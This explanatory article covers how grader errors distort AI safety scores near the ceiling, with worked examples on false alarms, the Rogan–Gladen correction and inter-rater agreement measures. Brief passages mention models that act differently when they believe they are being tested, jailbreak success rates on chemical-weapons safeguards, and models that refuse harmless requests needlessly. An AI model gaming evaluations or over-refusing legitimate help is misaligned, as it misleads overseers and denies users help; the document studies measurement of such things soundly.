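# Telling real safety differences from grader noise when models score near the ceiling

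## How a safety score is made and what happens near the ceiling

In a safety evaluation, researchers give an AI model a set of prompts and count how often its answers could cause or contribute to harm. Developers use the results to help decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards, and outside companies use them to rank models. As of late 2026, the leading models give acceptable answers to nearly every prompt in many of these tests, so their scores are close together, just under 100%. A published difference between two models can therefore depend on a few answers that a grader marked unsafe. Graders make mistakes, and at these scores there can be as many mistakes as unsafe answers. The methods for telling them apart come largely from older fields, including medical and educational testing.

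Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when a developer calls a new model safer than its predecessor, they mean it scored better on a set of tests somebody built. The claim is therefore only as sound as those tests.

### From one prompt to a percentage

Each item in a safety test is a prompt, such as a user's question about how many tablets of a common painkiller an adult can safely take in a day. The request looks innocent, but a wrong answer could do damage, and so could a right one if the user means to exceed the limit. Anthropic counts requests like this, where any harm would be unintended, alongside open requests for something harmful. The model answers with the daily maximum, a warning about the liver, and a sentence on what happens above that amount. A grader, which can be a person or a program, compares the answer with a rubric, the written rules that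 separate safe answers from unsafe ones, and returns a verdict. An "unsafe" verdict is called a flag, whether it is right or wrong.

The evaluators repeat this for every item and average the results. A model's unsafe rate is the share of its answers that are unsafe, and its safety score is one minus that rate. The published figure is an estimate of the safety score, because the evaluators count flags and can't directly observe which answers are truly unsafe.

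Public safety benchmarks ask different questions but calculate their scores in nearly the same way. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the common ones and found that they all give every model every item and score it by a plain average of yes/no verdicts. The paper's data for six benchmarks form tables of ones and zeros, with a row for each model and a column for each item. The fewer items a benchmark has, the more each verdict moves the score. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 items, so a single verdict moves a model's score by a full percentage point. On HarmBench, a set of 400 direct requests for harmful help, one verdict moves it by a quarter of a point, and on AIR-Bench 2024, with 5,694 items, by less than a fiftieth of a point.

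Some of these tests are multiple choice, so a program can score them against an answer key, but free-text answers need a rubric. A binary rubric labels each answer safe or unsafe. A graded rubric places it on a scale, usually of severity, which distinguishes a slightly careless answer from one that gives usable instructions for causing harm. Most of that detail is lost before publication because evaluators pick a threshold and report the share of answers on the wrong side of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes an example from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos 5.2. An automated judge scored transcripts from 1 to 10 for signs that the model believed it was being tested and acted on that belief, and Anthropic reported the share that scored 6 or higher. A transcript that scores 5 then counts the same as one that scores 1, and a slightly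 stricter judge near the threshold changes the result even though the model hasn't changed.

### Who grades, and who checks the grader

There are usually too many answers for people to grade. In the data that Spagliardi and colleagues used, running 82 models through AIR-Bench 2024 produced about 467,000 answers. Evaluators therefore often give the rubric to an LLM judge, a language model that grades the answers. How well this works depends on how much judgement the rubric requires. In CoBench, an internal test of how well a model finds the cause of engineering faults, Anthropic gives the automated grader the root cause that its engineers identified. A safety rubric seldom includes such an answer key. It describes a type of harm, which the grader then has to recognise. Two careful readers could disagree over the painkiller answer, because the sentence on what happens above the limit could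 warn one user and give another a dose to aim for.

Measuring how often a grader is wrong requires reference labels, which are verdicts treated as true. They usually come from trained people who follow a protocol. Comparing the grader's verdicts with these labels gives its detection rate (the share of unsafe answers it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of safe answers it flags). The miss rate is one minus the detection rate.

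Both rates depend on how accurate the reference labels are. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude models assessed each conversation for potential harm just after responding. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger automated classifier had flagged, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Any harmful conversation that the stronger classifier missed counts as harmless, so the 78% measures agreement with that classifier. The share of all harm that the method catches could be lower.

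### Errors that average out and errors that do not

If an LLM judge reads the painkiller answer ten times and flags it three times, its verdict on any one reading is partly luck. The choice of prompts is also partly luck, because another thousand from the same source would have exposed different weaknesses in the model. Statisticians call this random error. Its typical effect on an average falls with the square root of the number of items, so a test four times as long has half the random error.

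Now suppose the judge flags every answer that names a dose, because the rubric forbids "specific quantities", a rule written with explosives in mind. The judge gives the same wrong verdict in all ten readings and on every further prompt about medicines. This is systematic error, and a longer test measures it more precisely but does not remove it.

With yes/no verdicts, random error and bias are easy to confuse because a judge's mistakes can be individually random and still shift the score. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in a hundred, with no pattern to which ones. By chance, a model might get seven of these false alarms in a thousand answers, or thirteen. A longer test evens out this variation, but the judge still flags about one safe answer in a hundred, so the score stays shifted.

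### Why the ceiling is a special case

The ceiling is the region where graders mark nearly all answers safe. Three things change there, and the first is that fewer test items help to rank the models. An item that every model passes cannot separate them, so a test of a thousand prompts may contain only twenty that do. Spagliardi and colleagues say that only items on which models disagree carry ranking signal, and when they built shorter versions of the benchmarks, they first removed the items on which models hardly ever differed.

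Grading mistakes also stop offsetting each other near the ceiling. In the middle of the scale, a judge wrongly flags some safe answers and wrongly passes some unsafe ones, and these errors partly cancel. Near the ceiling there are hardly any unsafe answers, so almost every mistake is a false alarm. Because there are so many safe answers, even a small false-alarm rate produces as many flags as the real failures do.

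Russell (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, reports an extreme case from MagicSchool, a company whose AI products millions of teachers use. MagicSchool uses LLM judges to check its products' output for rare failures, including student safety failures. Initially, only 0.6% of the judges' flags were correct. The company then required repeated runs of a judge to agree before an answer failed, chose the judge model separately for each check, and softened the rubrics. Repeated runs reduce random error, while changing the model or rubric can also remove systematic error. The share of correct flags rose to 49%, so about half were still wrong. The judges still caught every case in a synthetic set of egregious failures, but that set didn't test whether they would catch milder ones. MagicSchool was monitoring a product rather than comparing models, but wrong flags can outnumber correct ones in either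 setting when failures are rare.

The last change is that scores have little room left to rise. A model that cuts its unsafe rate from 20% to 10% gains ten points. One that cuts it from 1% to 0.5% has also halved its unsafe answers, but it gains only half a point and can gain at most another half. The same proportional improvement adds fewer points as scores approach the ceiling, while the grader's false alarms take off just as many.

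Researchers call a benchmark saturated when it no longer separates the best models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation in 60 language-model benchmarks. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by its standard error, the typical size of the random error in that gap, to get a ratio R. The square of the standard error is the sum of s(1 − s)/m for the two scores, where s is the score and m is the number of items. The saturation index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the random error and close to 0 when the gap is large. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7), and 14 of those were above 0.9.

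Of the benchmarks under two years old, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years, and the trend with age was too weak to be statistically significant. Keeping the test items secret did not help prevent saturation, although only four of the 60 benchmarks did so. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula includes the number of items.

The count of 29 depends on the choice of m. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate. Suppose the top five models on a 1,000-item test score between 96% and 98%. With m at about 32, the index is 0.80, which is high saturation. With m at the full 1,000, it is 0.001, which is in the lowest class. When the researchers switched to the full number of items, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the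 same class. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the count. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning, coding and similar abilities, so the figures apply to safety tests only by analogy. The standard error in the formula accounts only for finite test size, and Akhtar and colleagues note that scores from judges need their own error estimates.

Saturation can be good news, because models that reach the ceiling of a valid safety test may have mastered what it tests, which is the aim. The problem is that people keep using the test to compare models afterwards.

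Many safety test scores are near the ceiling. In data from Spagliardi and colleagues, 67 of 77 models score above 95% on one older benchmark. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports the chance that a single attempt to get round a model's safeguards on chemical weapons succeeds. In November 2026, it was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both from OpenAI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a "slightly lower" rate of harmless responses to single prompts than for Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. Opus 5.5's results on election integrity are also lower, but the difference is within the margin of error.

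### Two models and one judge

In this made-up example, two models, A and B, answer the same 1,000 prompts. The truth about their answers is as follows.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Safe answers | True safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 995 | 99.5% |
| B | 15 | 985 | 98.5% |

Both models answer at least 980 of the prompts safely, so any real difference between them comes from at most 20 prompts. An LLM judge grades all 2,000 answers. For both models, it detects 80% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. These rates are respectable and close to those Zhang and colleagues report for conversations. The evaluators publish the share of each model's answers that the judge did not flag. On average, A's published score is a little less than one point higher than the other model's.

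Anyone who reads those scores sees neither the table nor the judge's error rates. Does the gap show that A is safer?

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, treats safety evaluations as experiments. Drawing on her training in laboratory science, she asks what the researchers actually measured and what claims that measurement supports. For A and B, the measurement is a difference in the number of flags. This difference could be due to chance, through the choice of prompts or random variation in the judge's verdicts. More prompts and repeated grading would settle that. The difference could also come from a bias in the grader, for instance if A phrases its answers in a way that this judge tends not to flag. More prompts would then only make the wrong conclusion look more certain, so someone has to check the verdicts against reference labels.

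Even a real, correctly graded difference in scores may reflect something other than safety. A model that declines the painkiller question gives no dangerous information and earns no flag, but it doesn't help a parent with a feverish child. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) points out that a model that refused everything would come top on refusals alone. The company's index therefore pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subject. It combines the rate of refusing the harmful requests with the rate of helpfully answering the harmless ones, giving refusals more weight. OpenAI likewise reports that, on difficult prompts from real use and from people trying to break the model, GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. If A had ten fewer unsafe answers than B and refused no more harmless requests, readiness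 to refuse would be a poor explanation of the gap. The 1,000 prompts in the example yield a safety score but no count of needless refusals, so they cannot rule out that explanation.

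## What a grader's mistakes do to a score when almost every answer is safe

In the example of models A and B, we know which answers are unsafe and both of the judge's error rates, so we can calculate how many flags to expect. A has 5 unsafe answers, and the judge, which detects 80% of unsafe answers, flags 4 of them on average. It also flags 1% of A's 995 safe answers, which adds an average of 9.95 flags. The calculation for B is the same.

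| Model | Unsafe answers flagged | Safe answers flagged | All flags | Share of flags that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 9.95 | 13.95 | 71% |
| B | 12 | 9.85 | 21.85 | 45% |

Most of the judge's flags on A's answers are wrong, and so are nearly half of its flags on B's. Near the ceiling, the usual measure of accuracy, the percentage of correct verdicts, does not show whether a judge can find unsafe answers. This judge is right on about 989 of A's 1,000 answers, but a judge that passed everything would be right on 995.

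### The floor under the unsafe rate

Let u be a model's true unsafe rate, d the judge's detection rate and f its false-alarm rate. The flagged rate p, the share of all answers that the judge flags, is then

p = d × u + f × (1 − u)

which is the same as

p = f + (d − f) × u.

In the second version, p rises in a straight line with u, starting from f. This judge flags 1% of answers on average even when a model gives no unsafe ones, so a perfect model scores 99.0% on average. A's published score is about 98.6% and B's is about 97.8%, although their true scores are 99.5% and 98.5%.

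The slope of the line is d − f, or 0.79 here. Every true difference between two models is multiplied by that slope, so the 1.0-point gap between A and B becomes 0.79. Ratios shrink more, because both models' flags include about ten false alarms. B has three times as many unsafe answers as A but only 1.6 times as many flags. Statisticians call d − f Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose flags carry no information because it flags safe and unsafe answers equally often.

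False alarms make a model look less safe than it is, and misses make it look safer. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out when the two cancel. In the notation used here, this happens when the unsafe rate u equals f/(f + 1 − d), which is 4.8% for this judge. The judge understates the safety of any model with a lower unsafe rate, and the error grows as that rate approaches zero.

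### Why misses leave so little trace

The flagged rate depends heavily on false alarms and hardly at all on misses. If the judge's detection rate fell from 80% to 40%, A's expected flags would drop from 14 to 12, but chance moves that count by three or four between runs. Doubling the false-alarm rate would add ten flags.

Searching for the misses directly is slow. The judge passes about 986 of A's answers, and one of those is unsafe, so a person who reads 100 of them at random has about a one-in-ten chance of finding it.

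A judge can also miss every defect in a batch. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM judge that checked AI agents handling customers' transactions over several turns. In one batch, the judge flagged nothing, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. An evaluator who saw only the judge's output would have reported a perfect score. No formula based on the number of flags could recover the 23 defects, because there were no flags to scale up.

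### Reversing the formula

Doctors who screen a population for a rare disease have the same problem, since most positive results can come from healthy people. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave an adjustment. It solves the flagged-rate formula for u:

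u = (p − f)/(d − f)

For A, this gives (1.395% − 1%)/0.79, or 0.5%, the true unsafe rate. For B, it gives 1.5%. The correction is exact if p, d and f are exact, but in practice evaluators have to estimate all three.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, uses an example to show how much that matters when the condition is rare. In an East African health study, 12 of the 225 pregnant participants who took a rapid HIV test tested positive (5.3%). In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given one false positive among 32 uninfected people. Correcting for those error rates lowers the estimate from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

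About four-fifths of the variance (the square of the standard error) comes from the 32 uninfected people. If none of them had tested positive, the corrected estimate would have been 5.7%. If two had, it would have been negative.

### What 200 labels can establish

Lee and colleagues apply the correction to LLM judges and add a confidence interval. Their notation is the reverse of the one used here, because they code a correct answer as 1 and estimate the share of correct answers. If "correct" means safe, their q₁ is the chance that the judge passes a safe answer, so the false-alarm rate f is 1 − q₁. Their q₀ is the chance that the judge rejects an unsafe answer, which is the detection rate d.

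The interval counts two sources of uncertainty. One is the limited number of test answers, n. The other is the calibration set, a collection of answers that both people and the judge have graded, with m₁ safe answers and m₀ unsafe ones. In the present letters, the variance of the corrected unsafe rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − u)² × f(1 − f)/m₁ + u² × d(1 − d)/m₀] / (d − f)².

Near the ceiling, the weights in this formula become very unequal. For A, (1 − u)² is 0.99 and u² is 0.000025, so uncertainty about the false-alarm rate carries over almost fully into the result, while uncertainty about the detection rate has almost no effect.

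Suppose the evaluators estimate f from 200 safe answers, of which the judge flags 2. Their estimate of A's unsafe rate is then 0.5%, with a 95% margin of about 2 points either way. Lee and colleagues also add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data behind each error rate, so that small counts don't look too certain. If the calibration set also holds 50 unsafe answers, of which the judge flags 40, the resulting interval for A's unsafe rate runs from zero to about 2.5%, and B's true rate of 1.5% is well inside it.

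Adding prompts barely narrows the margin. It would still be 1.7 points with an unlimited number of prompts, because the 200 labels would be the same. Each label also changes the estimate a lot. With 14 flags against A, the corrected unsafe rate is 1.1% if the judge raised one false alarm among the 200 safe answers, and slightly below zero if it raised three. A judge whose actual false-alarm rate is 1% raises three or more in 200 safe answers about a third of the time.

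Corrected rates sometimes fall below zero in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an LLM judge to check whether items that language models recommended were in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from 3 labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The study kept the raw rates as its main result.

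Some researchers replace a negative estimate with zero. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. It wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, so the researchers set the corrected rate to zero wherever it matched fewer than 3.2% of pairs. Such a zero means only that false alarms could explain every match. The study's confidence intervals are more informative because they allow for the uncertainty in both of GPT-5.4's error rates.

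### A gap can be better known than either score

Comparing two models removes most of this trouble if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, subtracts one corrected rate from the other. The false-alarm rate in the two numerators cancels, leaving

u_B − u_A = (p_B − p_A)/(d − f).

In the example, this is 0.79 points divided by 0.79, or 1.0 point. The false-alarm rate, f, is still in the denominator but has little effect there. A's corrected unsafe rate would be 1.7% if f were zero and 0% if f were 1.4%, but the gap between A and B would change only from 0.99 to 1.01 points.

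The detection rate affects the gap more than it affected either score. With the same flags, a detection rate of 60% would imply a gap of 1.3 points, and a rate of 90% would imply a gap of 0.9 points. But neither error rate can change which model comes out ahead, as long as the judge flags unsafe answers more often than safe ones.

The table below gives 95% margins in percentage points, based on the same calibration set of 200 safe and 50 unsafe answers. The margins assume that flags against the two models are independent. If the grader tends to flag both models on the same prompts, the margin on the gap between them is smaller.

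| Test prompts | Margin on A's unsafe rate | Margin on the gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 1.7 | 0.2 |

With 10,000 prompts, the evaluators could be confident that B gives more unsafe answers than A but still not know whether A's unsafe rate is 0.1% or 2%.

All of this assumes that the judge has the same detection rate and the same false-alarm rate on A's answers as on B's. Near the ceiling, a one-point difference in the false-alarm rate would create or erase a gap as large as the one in the example. Fiedler found a real comparison in which applying the same correction to both models favoured the wrong one with high confidence.

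When the assumption holds, the correction cannot change a ranking either, because it applies the same linear formula to every score. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removes the need for the assumption but adds noise. Lee and colleagues tried this on six models from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They treated the human votes as the truth and split the data 100 times into test and calibration parts. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, the raw scores never reproduced the full human ranking, while the corrected scores did so in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1, a better judge for this purpose, the raw scores reproduced the ranking in 86% of splits and the corrected scores in only 46%. When the researchers raised the calibration share from 10% to 40% of the data, the correction helped with GPT-4.1 too, and the corrected scores reproduced the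 ranking in 75% of splits, compared with 61% for the raw scores.

### How to spend the labels

Lee and colleagues also tested their interval in simulations with known true scores. The simulated judge had a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and it graded 1,000 answers. The calibration set held 100 safe and 100 unsafe answers. They varied the true share of correct answers from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points and repeated each case 10,000 times. An ordinary 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true score, except at a few values where the judge's errors canceled out. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time at every value.

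An interval can have correct coverage and still be wide. On the Chatbot Arena data, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the intervals were between 18 and 27 points wide, too wide to distinguish two models a point apart.

How the evaluators divide their labels between safe and unsafe answers changes the width. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot set first, about ten answers of each kind, to get rough error rates. The rest of the budget should then follow the rule

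m₀/m₁ ≈ (flagged rate / unflagged rate) × √(miss rate / false-alarm rate).

For A, the ratio is 0.06, so out of 200 labels, about 188 should go to safe answers and 12 to unsafe ones. In the simulations, this rule gave shorter intervals than an equal split.

The advice suits an estimate of one model's score. Evaluators need nearly the opposite when they estimate the gap between two models and assume the grader's error rates are the same for both. They then use the calibration set only to estimate d − f, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, and the detection rate is much more uncertain. By the formula for the gap's variance, the best split is about 160 unsafe answers and 40 safe ones. That split is poorly suited to checking whether the false-alarm rate is the same for both models, because the check needs many safe answers from each.

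Finding 160 unsafe answers, or even 12, from a model near the ceiling would take a very long search, so evaluators would have to take them from weaker models or write them on purpose. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the calibration set has a different mix of safe and unsafe answers from the test, because it uses only the two error rates from that set. In their simulation, other common corrections became biased when the mix changed. But the judge must catch unsafe answers in the calibration set at the same rate as those from the model under test. A blatant answer written for calibration is probably easier to catch than a rare unsafe answer from a model near the ceiling, which would make the estimated detection rate too high.

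People labelling answers could instead label a random sample of the model's own answers and ignore the judge. Lee and colleagues compare the two uses of a fixed labelling budget, assuming that the judge can grade an unlimited number of answers. The judge helps most when about half the answers are unsafe and least near the ends of the scale. Even a judge that is right 99% of the time on both safe and unsafe answers stops being worthwhile once the true safety score passes about 99%. The judge in the running example stops being worthwhile when the unsafe rate falls below 2.1%. Both A and B are below that rate, and for A, human labels alone would give less than a third of the variance that using the judge would.

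The result is different for the gap between A and B. Splitting 250 human labels between the two models, with no judge, gives a margin of error of about 2.5 points on the gap. Calibrating the judge with the same 250 labels and running it on 10,000 prompts reduces the margin to 0.5 points. This reduction depends entirely on the assumption that the judge's error rates are the same for both models.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares Rogan–Gladen with newer estimators that get more precision from the same labels. These estimators generally need labelled answers from each model under test, which takes more labelling than sharing one calibration set across models.

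### Certifying that a model is below a limit

A developer may only need to show that a model's unsafe rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this. The test uses the flagged-rate formula to convert the limit into a flagged rate, then subtracts an allowance for chance and for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. The model passes if its observed flagged rate is below the result.

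Suppose the limit on A's unsafe rate is 2%. A model at that limit would have 2.58% of its answers flagged (1% + 0.79 × 2%), or about 26 in 1,000. If the evaluators knew the judge's error rates exactly and accepted a 5% risk of passing such a model, A would pass with up to 17 flags. If they had estimated the error rates from 200 safe and 50 unsafe answers, A would pass with no more than 11. A's true unsafe rate is a quarter of the limit, and it averages 14 flags. It would pass about five times in six with known error rates, but only about one time in four with estimated ones.

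Feng and colleagues use "oracle gap" to mean the performance a test loses when the error rates are unknown. In their illustration, with 100 human labels, 10,000 judged answers and a limit of 25%, every practical method performed worse than a test with known error rates could. Near the ceiling, the false-alarm rate is large compared with the limit, so estimating that rate imprecisely hurts performance more.

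### When only bounds on the error rates are available

Evaluators without a calibration set can still try a range of plausible error rates, as Edwards and colleagues suggest, and discard combinations that could not have produced the observed flags. Leaving chance aside, A's flagged rate of 1.4% rules out any false-alarm rate above 1.4%. If every flag is correct, A's unsafe rate is 1.7% if the judge detects 80% of unsafe answers, but 7% if it detects only 20%. A low flagged rate is therefore good evidence that the judge raises few false alarms, but it is weak evidence that the model is safe unless someone has measured the judge's detection rate.

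The method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) first uses a small set of labelled answers to set a range for the grader's detection rate and another for its false-alarm rate, each with a 75% probability of containing the true value. It then searches for the unsafe rate, detection rate and false-alarm rate that make all the observed verdicts most likely, keeping the last two within their ranges. The ranges stop a handful of odd labels from pulling the estimate towards implausible values, and they narrow as labels accumulate.

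With 2 false alarms in 200 safe answers, the range for the false-alarm rate is about 0.6% to 2.5%. A's flagged rate rules out false-alarm rates above 1.4%, so only the lower bound affects the result. If the detection rate is 80%, A's unsafe rate is between zero and 1.0%. This looks much tighter than the 2-point margin from Rogan–Gladen, partly because it uses a 75% range rather than a 95% interval. The calculation also ignores chance variation in A's flags.

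Bounds reduce variance but can introduce bias. If the assumed error rates are wrong, the estimate stays wrong however much data the judge grades, whereas an unconstrained method eventually gets it right. Shen and colleagues prove that, for small mistakes in the assumed values, a mistake in the detection rate causes u/(1 − u) times as much bias as an equal mistake in the false-alarm rate. For A, a one-point mistake in the false-alarm rate therefore causes 199 times as much bias as a one-point mistake in the detection rate.

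The researchers tested the method on SafeRLHF, a dataset with human safety labels, using answers from Alpaca-7B and a Llama model as the judge. The method's mean squared error was about 9% lower than that of the best existing methods. A second version, which groups the answers by the judge's confidence and fits separate error rates for each group, cut the mean squared error by more than 30% when labels were scarce. The typical error shrinks less than the squared error, so a 30% cut in squared error would reduce a margin of error of 2.0 points to about 1.7.

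The gain may not carry over to scores near the ceiling. The simulations used failure rates between 40% and 60%, where labelled examples of both kinds are plentiful. Shen and colleagues warn that the estimates become poorly determined when the labelled set contains few examples of the rarer kind. Their proofs also assume that each error rate is a single fixed value, while the method uses the same labels to set ranges for the error rates and to compute the estimate.

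## Measuring how well graders agree

Correcting a judge's score requires reference labels, and the people who supply those labels also disagree. Evaluators can have two people grade the same answers and measure how well their verdicts match. Near the ceiling, the result depends heavily on which measure of agreement they use. The same two graders can get 0.97 on one measure and 0.23 on another.

### Several measures of the same verdicts

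Suppose two graders each read the same 1,000 answers, with these results.

| | Second grader flags | Second grader passes |
|---|---|---|
| **First grader flags** | 5 | 15 |
| **First grader passes** | 15 | 965 |

Percent agreement, a, is the share of answers on which the verdicts match, here (5 + 965)/1,000, or 97%. Each grader flags 20 answers, so both would give a safety score of 98.0%, even though they agree on only 5 of the flagged answers.

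Agreement on unsafe verdicts leaves out the answers that both graders pass. It is

2 × (answers both flag) / (first grader's flags + second grader's flags),

or 10/40, which is 25%. When one of these graders flags an answer, there is a one-in-four chance that the other flags it too.

Cohen's kappa compares a with e, the agreement that two graders would reach if their verdicts were unrelated and each kept the same flagged rate. If those rates are p₁ and p₂, then

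e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) and kappa = (a − e)/(1 − e).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two graders who each flag 2% of answers independently would agree on 96.08% of answers, almost always because both pass the answer. The graders in the table agree on 97%, which is 0.92 points above chance out of a possible 3.92, so kappa is 0.23.

Now suppose about half the answers are unsafe and the graders still disagree on 30 of them. Both flag 485, both pass 485, and each flags 15 that the other passes. Percent agreement is 97% again, but graders would agree by chance only half the time, so kappa is 0.94. The 30 disagreements are now few compared with the 485 answers both graders flag, whereas in the earlier example both flagged only 5.

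Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of graders and with both yes/no verdicts and graded scales. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021) defines it as 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if graders drew their verdicts at random from the pool of all verdicts. For the table above, alpha equals kappa to three decimal places.

The intraclass correlation is mostly for numerical scores, such as severity from 1 to 10. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

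variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between graders on the same answer).

With yes/no verdicts and equal flagged rates, it is the same as kappa in a large sample.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. If p is the average of the two flagged rates, AC1 is (a − g)/(1 − g), with g = 2p(1 − p). In the table, g is only 3.9%, and AC1 is 0.97.

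| Measure | 2% flagged | 50% flagged | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 97% | 97% | How often two verdicts match |
| Agreement on unsafe verdicts | 25% | 97% | How often a second grader confirms a flag |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.23 | 0.94 | Agreement beyond that of unrelated graders with the same flagged rates |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.97 | 0.94 | Agreement beyond lucky guesses, if graders who rarely flag also rarely guess |

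### The kappa paradox

Statisticians have argued for decades about whether kappa is flawed because it can be low when agreement is high. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this "paradox" in 1990, together with a second one, in which kappa rises when graders differ more in how often they say yes. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) gives examples of the second paradox in which two raters agree on 60% of cases. Kappa is 0.13 if the raters say yes to 60% and 70% of cases, and 0.26 if they say yes to 60% and 30%. Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting agreement on positive and negative verdicts separately. For the graders above, agreement is 25% for unsafe verdicts and 98.5% for safe ones.

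Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, attributes kappa's low values under high agreement to the way it corrects for chance. In one of his examples, two raters sort 125 people into two categories. They agree on 118, all in the more common category, and disagree on the other 7. Agreement is 94.4%, but Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is slightly negative. Gwet considers these raters reliable and calls the result contrary to intuition.

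Gwet's alternative, AC1, assumes that each rater is certain about some cases and guesses the rest by coin toss. Agreement counts as luck only if at least one rater guessed, and in those cases the raters agree half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet approximates it by 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when raters use both categories equally and close to 0 when one category is rare. Multiplying this by the one-half chance of agreement gives g = 2p(1 − p). AC1 therefore assumes that raters who rarely use a category rarely guess.

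Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that g is also the rate at which two unrelated raters would disagree. AC1 therefore rises as a category becomes rarer, even if the raters are no better at recognising it. In one of their examples, two raters each say yes to 90% of cases and disagree as often as those rates allow, yet AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11. In the safety example, two graders who each flagged 20 of the 1,000 answers at random would have an AC1 of about 0.96 on average, compared with 0.97 for the graders in the table.

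Gwet is right that a low kappa doesn't necessarily mean the graders were careless. Suppose two judges each have the running example's detection rate of 80% and false-alarm rate of 1%, and make their mistakes independently. Their kappa is 0.65 on a set in which half the answers are unsafe, but 0.23 on model A's answers, even though their error rates are the same. However, most of each judge's flags on A are false alarms, which an AC1 near 1 would not reveal.

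A comparison of two models near the ceiling depends on the flags, so kappa's low value is the more useful warning. The "paradox" of a low kappa mostly reflects low agreement on unsafe verdicts. When both graders flag a share p of the answers and their agreement on unsafe verdicts is s, kappa equals (s − p)/(1 − p), which is almost the same as s when p is small. Evaluators could report s itself with the counts behind it, so readers can judge how uncertain it is. In the example, the two graders each read 1,000 answers but share only five flags, so the 95% margin on the 25% agreement is about 18 points either way.

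Real safety data can be more extreme. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six LLM judges grade answers to 300 requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance. Each judge graded every answer in English and in five translations. On whether the model had refused, the verdicts of one judge, Command-A, matched across languages 99.89% of the time, yet its alpha was 0.00. A single "refused" verdict among its 1,800 would produce exactly those two figures. In that case the verdicts hardly varied, so the alpha is weak evidence against the judge and the 99.89% is equally weak evidence in its favour. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting both raw agreement and alpha.

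Many studies describe kappa in words using Landis and Koch's scale, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes. Applying the scale to AC1 makes agreement on the same verdicts sound stronger. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565, which is "moderate", and an AC1 of 0.757, which would be "substantial".

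### Why a good result on a balanced set does not carry over

Evaluators need both safe and unsafe answers to check a judge, so they often build a set with plenty of each. If exactly half the answers are unsafe, the kappa between the judge and the reference labels equals d − f, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. For the judge in the running example that is 0.79, or "substantial". The same judge's kappa is only 0.64 on B's answers and 0.42 on A's. Its percent agreement with the labels rises as kappa falls, from 89.5% on the balanced set to 98.9% on A's answers.

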